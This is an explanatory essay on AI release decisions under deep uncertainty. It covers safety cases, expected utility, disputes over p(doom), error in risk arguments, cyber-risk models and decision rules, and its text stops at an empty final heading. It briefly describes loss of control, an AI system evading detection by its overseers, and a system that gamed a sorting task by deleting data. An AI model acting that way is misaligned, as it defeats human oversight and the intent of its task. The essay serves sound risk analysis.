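# Deciding whether an advanced AI system is safe enough to release when its risks are deeply uncertain

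## The release decision and the kinds of uncertainty it involves

A *release decision* is a developer's choice about whether to make an AI system available, to whom, and under what conditions. It covers use inside the developer's own company as well as public access. Developers have to make this decision for every new model, often before anyone can say how likely serious harm is, and sometimes before anyone can list the ways it could happen. Decision theory, safety engineering and policy analysis all have tools for making decisions under this kind of uncertainty. Which tool fits depends on what the decision-maker knows.

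### A decision from April 2026

Early in 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was training a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs suggested that its abilities were unusually strong. Before letting staff use an early version widely, the company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behavior to guard against damage to its own infrastructure, which it had never done for an earlier model. Staff got access on 24 February. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability can help defenders repair flaws, but it can also help attackers break in.

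A developer deciding whether to release a model has three basic options. It can *release* the model to anyone who signs up or pays. It can make a *limited release*, to chosen users, for chosen purposes or under extra controls. Or it can *hold* the model back. A company that keeps a model from customers may still use it on its own systems, which is also a release decision. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that outsiders know far less about how developers make that internal choice than about public releases.

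Anthropic chose to release the model to only a small number of partners, and only for defensive cybersecurity. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this restriction. Anthropic explained on a later product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that it had developed its Fable models to release abilities of this level more broadly.

Four months after Mythos Preview, a competitor, OpenAI, faced much the same choice. After early tests of its Astra model, the company could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security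 rules. In September it released Astra anyway, with a warning about how good the model was at defeating cyber defences. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, attributed the decision to the "years of research and big bets" behind the model. A developer that delays release earns nothing from customers on what it has spent, while its rivals keep working.

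### Who decides, and on what evidence

At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the results mean for the company's risk assessment. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested Mythos Preview and contributed their results to that assessment. In US aviation, by contrast, Ziosi and colleagues note that the regulator, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

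The decision-maker gets a safety assessment based largely on two kinds of test. Capability tests show what a model can do when skilled people try to get dangerous work out of it. Safeguard tests show how well filters, monitoring and access controls resist attempts to bypass them. Developers also look for signs of what a model tends to do unprompted, such as taking actions its instructions forbid.

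None of these results measures risk, and they can stop being informative just when the decision gets hard. Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so those tests no longer showed the extent of its abilities. The company relied instead on performance trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on staff impressions, which it called subjective. Late in the process, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

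Several older industries use a *safety case* to connect test results to a conclusion about safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The developer usually writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide.

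They sketch an example for a general-purpose model that anyone with a free online account can use:

- **Objective:** the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people stays below one in ten million per year.
- **Argument:** the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it stays below a list of capability limits.
- **Evidence:** evaluation reports, a report from outside testers, and a record of how experts chose the limits.
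- **Scope:** the model as described, with its monitoring in place, and with an allowance for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt it and what tools they attach to it. Once that allowance is used up, the developer must write a new case.

The argument depends most on the step from "the model stays below these limits" to "the chance is below one in ten million". No test can produce that number, which depends on whether the experts set the limits in the right places. Buhl and colleagues therefore insist that a safety case must justify its limits as well as show that the model stays within them. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. How much confidence a given case deserves is a separate question about risk thresholds.

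### Hazard, harm and "safe enough"

Safety engineers have standard terms for the parts of a risk. The definitions here come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm (its *likelihood*) with how bad the harm would be (its *severity*). Likelihood depends on who is exposed to the hazard, whether something sets it off, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage.

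For Mythos Preview, the hazard was the model's ability to produce working cyberattacks. One possible harm is a hospital network outage, and its severity depends on how many patients suffer and how badly. Its likelihood depends on how many malicious people can use the model, how often they get a working attack from it, and whether defenders fix the flaw in time. Limiting release to defenders keeps the model from most attackers and gives defenders a head start on repairs.

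Multiplying likelihood by severity is a natural way to combine them, but the product doesn't distinguish smaller, more likely accidents from larger, rarer ones. A 1-in-100 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people and a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of one that kills 10,000 both equal 0.1 expected deaths a year. Many people would accept the first risk but refuse the second, and the calculation doesn't show that they are wrong.

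Deciding whether a system is "safe enough" requires a judgment about how much risk to accept. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Even perfect knowledge of a risk's likelihood and severity would not settle how much of it to accept, or for whose benefit. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview's help with known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible", and went ahead with a limited release. Someone with the same facts who valued the benefits less could have decided against it. The judgment is harder when one model poses several risks. Ziosi and colleagues find no agreed way to add up economic damage, physical injury and violations of rights, or to decide whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole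 model unacceptable.

### Expected utility

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty brings likelihood and value together in one number. Give every possible outcome a *utility*, a number for how good or bad it is. For each option, weight the utility of each outcome by its probability, and add up:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

*A* is an option, *o* is a possible outcome, *P* is the probability of that outcome if one takes the option, and *U* is the outcome's utility. According to the theory, one should choose the option with the highest total across all possible outcomes.

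Choosing between actions under uncertainty requires knowing how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as how the outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without it is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it is better.

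A release decision has the same form. The utilities in the table below are illustrative, and *p* is the probability that the safeguards fail and serious harm follows.

| Option | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −990 | 10 − 1,000*p* |
| Limited release | 4 | −96 | 4 − 100*p* |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Release is best if *p* is below about 0.67%, and limited release is best between that and 4%. Above 4%, the developer should hold the model. The calculation is easy given the list of outcomes, the utilities and *p*, but in real release decisions any of these can be missing.

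### From known risk to ignorance

With a *known risk*, the decision-maker can list the outcomes and has good grounds for their probabilities. One example is a content filter on a model already in wide use. If reviewers check a random sample of 100,000 forbidden requests every month, and the filter consistently lets about 30 through, the developer can fairly expect a failure rate near 0.03% next month, provided that users go on behaving as they have. Even this risk would stop being known if attackers found a new way past the filter.

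*Bounded uncertainty* means that the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single figure within it. Ransomware attacks on small firms are a plausible case. There is a record of attacks from before AI could help, and analysts can divide an attack into steps and estimate how much easier AI makes each one. Ziosi and colleagues describe researchers applying this method to nine cyber risks. Analysts might be able to defend a range of 1% to 3%, but nothing narrower. A *set of probabilities* contains every probability assignment that the evidence doesn't rule out. Sometimes a range is enough to make the decision. In the table, limited release is the best option at every probability between 1% and 3%. But if the range runs from 0.5% to 5%, each of the three options is best somewhere within it, and expected utility alone is not enough to decide between them.

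The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that some uncertainty cannot be measured. In *Knightian uncertainty*, as the term is used here, the decision-maker can list the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. The usual AI example is loss of control, in which a system acts against the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. This outcome can be described, but Ziosi and colleagues observe that there are no relevant historical data from which to estimate its probability. Theorists dispute whether a decision-maker is ever truly unable to assign probabilities. Those who accept that this happens can use decision rules that don't require probabilities, such as maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

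Under *ignorance*, the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. A general-purpose model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools and other systems they connect it to, and much of this happens after release. The list therefore omits harms that arise from combinations nobody has built yet. A safety case cannot rule out such harms, which is why Ziosi and colleagues warn that relying on one may create a false sense of safety. Ignorance can also affect the assessment itself. After finding late oversights in its testing of Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it was not confident it had found all such problems.

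Several of these situations can arise with one model. Its developer may have good measurements of how well a filter works, a rough range for the risk of cybercrime, and no usable figure for loss of control. The uncertainty about a risk can also change. Research can identify a harm that no one had foreseen, and experience can provide a probability range for a harm that had none. The chance to learn more is a reason to wait, but a weak one if the missing knowledge can only come from use. The same lack of information also makes it hard to estimate the downsides of waiting.

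### Deep uncertainty

Policy analysts use a broader concept called *deep uncertainty*. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces at work are related, what probabilities to give the key variables, or how to value the outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the same three parts, but refers to what experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on.

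Knightian uncertainty applies when probabilities are missing. Deep uncertainty includes that case, but it can also arise when people are each sure of their probabilities and disagree. Suppose a developer's safety team puts *p* at 0.2% and an outside critic puts it at 6%. By the table, the team should favour release and the critic should favour holding the model. Neither is in Knightian uncertainty, but the board that has to hear them both is in deep uncertainty because it has no accepted way to settle which figure is right.

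People who agree on the probability may still disagree about release. Suppose everyone accepts that *p* is 2%, where limited release is the best option in the table. A critic who thinks the harms are ten times worse than the developer does will multiply both losses by ten. Release is then best only when *p* is below about 0.07%, and limited release is best from there up to about 0.4%, so at 2% the critic wants the model held. More testing of the model will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is.

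The zero in the "hold" row is also disputable, because it assumes that nothing happens if the developer withholds the model. If a rival will have a similar model within months, holding may leave defenders unprepared, and the entry should be negative. If a release spurs rivals to hurry, the entries for release are too high. OpenAI's trouble in clearing Astra, four months after Mythos Preview, is some evidence that rivals catch up quickly. But neither that evidence nor any test of the two models can show whether rivals would have moved more slowly if Anthropic had withheld its model.

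## Whether probabilities of AI harm can be estimated

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a post that accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives and drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists this estimate alongside 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

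People in the field call such a figure *p(doom)*. The figures are less comparable than they look, because Hubinger's has a ten-year limit and Amodei's seems to include outcomes short of extinction. Axios adds that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Analysts can't simply put a number used that way into an expected-utility calculation as if it were a measurement. Critics argue that no number for AI catastrophe should be used in such a calculation.

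### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) identify three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: from past cases, from a theory, or from a forecaster's judgment. They argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a *reference class*. Picking the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

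A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones. They can model how the frequency of impacts changes with their energy, and extrapolate to larger ones. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop and how governments will respond to it.

That leaves judgment, and forecasters disagree widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with strong records of predicting world events, tried to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were:

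| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

Comparing track records won't settle the disagreement either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, while G reports 1% whenever it is lower than that, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, F's expected lead averages about 0.01 on those questions and about 0.0001 over all questions. Random variation in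 the average score over *N* questions is about √(0.1/*N*), so it takes around a hundred million questions for the variation to fall well below F's lead. With another common rule, the Brier score, it takes about a trillion questions to tell F from G.

The same logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to report the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They acknowledge that there are also reasons for underestimation, but don't discuss them because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. This omission makes their case that the estimates are too high weaker than their case that they are unreliable.

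Forecasters can assign probabilities only to outcomes that someone has described. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that advanced AI goes beyond Knightian uncertainty because no one has thought of many of its possible harms.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one. They don't object to companies consulting forecasts privately, or to forecasts of milestones such as test scores. On this view, a developer may use a forecast to decide whether to release a model, but a government shouldn't base a ban on one. This distinction is hard to maintain for the riskiest models, because releasing them exposes outsiders to harm, and those outsiders could reasonably ask the developer for the same kind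 of justification.

A late-2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal is also sceptical of p(doom). Its two authors, who have spent years criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment, want analysts to examine each supposed path to catastrophe, along with the assumptions and mathematics behind it. By their account, a 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing potent greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI that could commandeer factories to make gases couldn't also make warheads. They also think extinction is the wrong test, since a nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable. Their criticism leaves room for estimates of more specific harms, such as criminals using AI to attack companies, which have closer precedents.

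### Estimating the steps instead

Extinction by AI has no precedent, but its component steps might. The legal scholar Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, made this reply to Narayanan and Kapoor a few weeks after their essay appeared. Most extinction scenarios require that someone builds AI more capable than people, that its behaviour conflicts with human interests, and that humanity then dies out as other displaced species have. For the first step, there are the games and tests at which AI already beats people. For the second, there are cases such as a system that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. For the third, there is the rate at which other species have died out under human dominance, 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. Tokson proposes estimating each step and multiplying:

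$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(S)\times P(M\mid S)\times P(E\mid S, M)$$

*S* is the arrival of superhuman AI, *M* is a serious conflict with human interests, and *E* is extinction. The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the precedents support 30% to 90% for the first factor, 5% to 50% for the second and 2% to 40% for the third. The product then lies between 0.03% and 18%, a range about as wide as the tournament's. The second factor is also harder to estimate than the examples suggest, because they show that existing systems go wrong, whereas the factor is the chance that a far more capable system would. Still, two people who disagree about the total can find out which factor they disagree on and look for evidence about it.

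Tokson relies only partly on multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. Governments already act on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities, and for AI Tokson favours maximin, which requires no probabilities because it compares options only by their worst possible outcomes.

### The probability behind a choice

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply more generally that anyone who makes a choice acts as if some probabilities were true, so declining to state them only hides them. In the release table used earlier, releasing the model has the highest expected utility only if the chance of serious harm is below about 0.67%. A developer that accepts those utilities and releases the model, while insisting that nobody can estimate the risk, is acting as if the risk were below that threshold. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and contested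 expert probabilities are all there is to work with when a choice can't be avoided and doing nothing is also an option. The engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either.

But an implied probability isn't an estimate of the risk. Releasing the model doesn't show that the risk is below 0.67%, and a developer that follows a rule such as maximin may not be relying on any probability. The Bayesian reply does justify asking a developer why it thinks the risk is below the level at which its decision would change. That question can be easier to answer than how large the risk is.

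Narayanan and Kapoor say in their essay that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. One commenter pointed out that if nobody can estimate this risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

A policy decision depends on how much an action changes the risk, which p(doom), the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, doesn't measure. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a developer releases a model and 9.9% if it doesn't. Releasing the model adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, so someone who multiplies the harm by 10% overstates the expected harm from release a hundredfold. An expected utility calculation needs a separate probability for each option, and hardly any published estimates provide them.

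### When the assessment is wrong

Safety assessments often use much smaller probabilities than p(doom). The example safety case from Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of one in ten million per year. When the probabilities are this small, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the result.

As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable*, an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability *if the argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

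$$P(X) = P(A)\times P(X\mid A) + P(\neg A)\times P(X\mid \neg A)$$

where ¬*A* means that the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. It looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the chance of catastrophe would be one in a thousand. The total is

$$0.999\times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3}\times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

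or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a smaller first term hardly helps. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the report had given that figure instead of one in a billion, the reader's total would still be one in a million.

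Ord and colleagues think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Hospital staff, with lives at stake, get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. To judge a particular argument, Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at its background theory (*T*), the model built from that theory (*M*) and the calculations (*C*):

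$$P(A) = P(T)\times P(M\mid T)\times P(C)$$

In an AI safety case, the theory might be that a system unable to do certain tasks can't contribute to mass deaths. The model would be the list of tasks and limits, and the calculations would be the test scores. If a reviewer is 99% confident in the theory, 95% in the list and 99% in the scores, there is about a 7% chance that the argument is flawed. If the yearly risk is one in 10,000 when the argument is flawed, this possibility adds about seven in a million to the total, which is about seventy times the limit of one in ten million. Anthropic discovered oversights in its testing of Mythos Preview late, which suggests that 99% confidence in the scores may be too high.

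A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this for estimates in general, but an estimate of one in a billion has very little room to fall and much more room to rise. The reverse is true of very high estimates. In response to the worry that some chance of error always remains, they note that a second argument helps if its flaws are independent of the first's. If two such arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only one time in a million. Two assessments of an AI system that use the same test results are not independent in this way.

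Narayanan and Kapoor accept the point about error but conclude that a forecaster who allows for it must be guessing, because no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong. That is true, but a guess can still be useful. A reviewer who can't say whether the chance of a flaw in the model is 1% or 10% knows enough to distrust its risk estimate of one in a billion.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

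Analysts can allow for the chance that an argument is flawed without knowing what it left out. Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure for finding some of these omissions. They sort catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that "God alone knows". They aim to move events out of the last group before they happen. Analysts who rely only on records tend to assume that nothing worse than the worst past event can occur.

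Their model is an exercise that the US government sets for insurers. In one scenario, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The instructions give the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed, and each insurer has to estimate its losses. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist gets instructions for a nerve agent from an AI system, makes five vials of it in a laboratory, and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people that morning. The procedure would then run as follows:

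1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes one detailed scenario.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimates how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates into a revised figure for the risk.
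5. It publishes the scenario and the figures, then starts again with a new scenario.

The calculation uses a standard insurance model in which losses arrive in sudden jumps. Total losses by time *t* are

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where *N(t)* is the number of events so far and *Z* is the loss from each. If events of one kind happen λ times a year on average and cost ξ each, the expected yearly loss is λξ. Suppose a familiar kind of attack happens once every two years and costs $40 million. Its expected loss is $20 million a year. Underwriters then price an imagined attack at one in 500 years and $5 billion, which adds $10 million. An analyst who looks only at history reports $20 million instead of $30 million. If casual reflection would have led that analyst to allow for a fifth of the imagined risk anyway, the shortfall is $8 million.

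Carpenter and colleagues call this shortfall a bias, and prove that it grows with the frequency and cost of the imagined events. But they measure it against their own procedure's estimate. Unless the underwriters' prices are about right on average, the result doesn't show that the history-only analyst is further from the truth. They assume the prices are about right, but no one can check a price for an event that has never happened.

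Separating writers from underwriters is meant to stop frightening stories from inflating the estimate. A writer can describe the end of the world, and an underwriter can still judge its probability to be close to zero. This depends on the underwriters staying calm. Carpenter and colleagues find that when they don't, overestimating the risk of one scenario can be enough to trigger an unwarranted ban, especially in the early rounds.

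Some events will remain unimagined however many rounds the agency runs, and the final figure will not account for them. Writers tend to invent scenarios that resemble familiar ones. The basic model also treats disasters as independent, although one new exploit may set off a series of attacks, and it leaves out harms that build up slowly. Publishing scenarios could teach attackers, and an AI system trying to avoid detection could choose something its overseers hadn't thought of. Although the procedure reduces ignorance, the underwriters still have no reference class for an unprecedented event. They do, however, have a specific sequence of steps to judge, unlike someone asked for p(doom).

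### Models of AI-enabled cybercrime

Some of the most detailed quantitative work concerns cybercrime, which leaves more records than most of the dangers people fear from AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as both setting out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. They find that most published estimates for AI do neither in full and stop at measuring capabilities.

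*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends using *Bayesian networks* to estimate the probability of harm. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model can write working exploits, and an attack succeeds 10% of the time if the model has this ability and 2% of the time if it doesn't. The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. If a test then confirms the ability, the figure rises to 10%. Analysts can also use the network to reason from effect to cause. If they know only that an attack succeeded, the chance that the model has the ability rises from 30% to 68%. Real networks have many more nodes, and analysts estimate the probabilities from test results, crime data and expert opinion.

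The nine cyber risk models mentioned earlier are networks of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected yearly loss from four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. The team first estimated each factor without AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI able to complete test tasks of increasing difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and estimated again. A computer drew values at random from these ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses. Asking experts about all nine scenarios would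 have taken too long, so the team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss, but the spread of the estimates matters more for a release decision. On ransomware, where the team could compare the two groups, some of the human experts' estimates of the increase were more than ten times the language model's. The human estimates were also so skewed that the average lay above the middle half of the results, so a minority of very bad cases accounted for much of the expected loss. In almost every scenario, the uncertainty grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Since then, Mythos Preview has reached or approached the maximum score on many of Anthropic's own tests, so current models are probably closer to the capability levels where the estimates are most uncertain.

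Multiplying uncertain factors inevitably produces some of this width. If AI might leave each of the four factors unchanged or triple it, the total could stay the same or rise 81-fold. Better data would narrow the ranges, but attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Jackson and colleagues add that security companies, which supply much of the data, may exaggerate threats to sell products. They also note that no dataset exists for checking a model of intolerable AI risk. They are somewhat encouraged by shipping and chemical plants, where analysts have built useful Bayesian networks despite having few accidents to learn from.

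Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present. They published the numbers partly so that experts could see exactly where they disagree. Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable than estimates of the total loss. In a risk model that multiplies four factors, a control that halves the number of attackers halves the expected loss, whatever the other three factors are, provided it leaves them unchanged. A developer can use this to choose between two safeguards. To decide whether to release an AI model, the developer also needs to know the size of the loss, and estimates of that can still differ more than tenfold.

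## Rules for choosing without agreed probabilities

A developer with no agreed estimate of the risk still has to choose whether to release its model, limit access to it or hold it back. Decision theorists have been proposing rules for such choices since about 1950. Some of the rules use no probabilities, and a later one uses a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Different rules can lead to different decisions about the same model.

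### A decision with three possible states

To use any of these rules, a decision-maker lists the options and the *states*, meaning the ways the world might turn out to be, and gives each option a payoff in each state. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out several of the rules in this form. The payoffs here are illustrative:

| Option | Safe | Moderate hazard | Severe hidden hazard |
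|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −50 | −1,000 |
| Limited release | 60 | 10 | −100 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | −20 |

In the second state, the model makes a familiar harm, such as fraud, moderately worse. In the third, it has a dangerous ability that testing missed. Holding the model back still leads to a loss of 20 in the third state, because a rival releases a similar model anyway.

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, but that rule eliminates none of the options here, because release is best if the model is safe, limited release is best if the hazard is moderate, and holding is best if the hazard is severe.

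### Rules that need no probabilities

*Maximin*, which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad, comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Wald's work of 1950 for it. Write *u(a, s)* for the payoff of option *a* in state *s*. The rule is then

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{s}\ u(a,s)$$

The worst payoffs are −1,000 for release, −100 for limited release and −20 for holding, so maximin favours holding.

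The economist Leonid Hurwicz wanted a rule that also took account of the best case. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz first stated it in a discussion paper of February 1951. The decision-maker picks an optimism weight α between 0 and 1 and gives each option the score

$$H(a)=\alpha\,\max_{s}u(a,s)+(1-\alpha)\,\min_{s}u(a,s)$$

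This rule gives the best case a weight of α and the worst case a weight of 1 − α, so it is the same as maximin when α is 0. In the table, release scores 1,100α − 1,000, limited release scores 160α − 100, and holding scores 20α − 20. Holding scores highest when α is below about 0.57, limited release when α is between about 0.57 and 0.96, and release when α is above about 0.96. A developer using this rule would therefore choose release only if it gave the best case more than 22 times the weight of the worst.

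A much older idea is to treat every state as equally likely when there is no reason to think otherwise. People usually associate it with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, although Jacob Bernoulli stated the underlying principle earlier. With *n* states, the rule is

$$\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}u(a,s)$$

The averages are about −317 for release, −10 for limited release and −6.7 for holding, so this rule narrowly favours holding.

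The statistician Leonard Savage proposed *minimax regret* in 1951 as an improvement on maximin. The *regret* of an option in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. The rule minimises the largest regret:

$$\min_{a}\ \max_{s}\ \Big[\max_{b}u(b,s)-u(a,s)\Big]$$

Here *b* ranges over all the options, including *a*. The best payoffs in the three states are 100, 10 and −20, which gives these regrets:

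| Option | Safe | Moderate hazard | Severe hidden hazard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 60 | 980 | 980 |
| Limited release | 40 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Hold | 100 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

Limited release has the smallest maximum regret. Maximin and minimax regret differ here because only minimax regret counts the 100 points a developer gives up by withholding a safe model as a loss.

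Researchers use the minimax regret rule when several models of a problem are credible and nobody can rank them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) derives candidate policies from 100 versions of models that link climate and the economy, then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the versions. It averages over uncertain parameters within each version and uses the worst-case comparison only across versions. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe a related use of regret to find robust options, which do acceptably well across many futures.

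Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to AI development. In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator has to fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan looks for the shares with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the loss compared with choosing the shares once the facts are known. For the safety technologies Gan tested, this maximum regret is small unless safety work also advances capabilities. A technology Gan did not test could make it larger.

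### Break-even probabilities

Suppose instead that the developer is willing to assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to the three states. The expected utility is then 75.5 for release, 53.9 for limited release and −0.2 for holding, so release is best, even though it could result in a utility of −1,000.

A developer that doubts the 1% figure can do a *break-even analysis*, which means working out how high the probability would have to be to change the decision. Compared with limited release, release gains 40 if the model is safe, loses 60 if the hazard is moderate, and loses 900 if it is severe. Keep the probability of moderate hazard at 0.09 and let *q* be the probability of severe hazard. The two options are equal when

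$$40(0.91-q)-60(0.09)-900q=0$$

which gives *q* = 31/940, or about 3.3%. Below that, release has the higher expected utility. Above it, limited release does, until *q* reaches about 40% and holding becomes best.

As with the earlier release table, if the whole range of probabilities falls on one side of the threshold, the range is enough to make the decision. But the threshold depends on the other inputs. If the probability of moderate hazard were zero, the threshold would rise to 4.3%, and if that probability were above 40%, release would never be better than limited release.

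### Sets of probabilities

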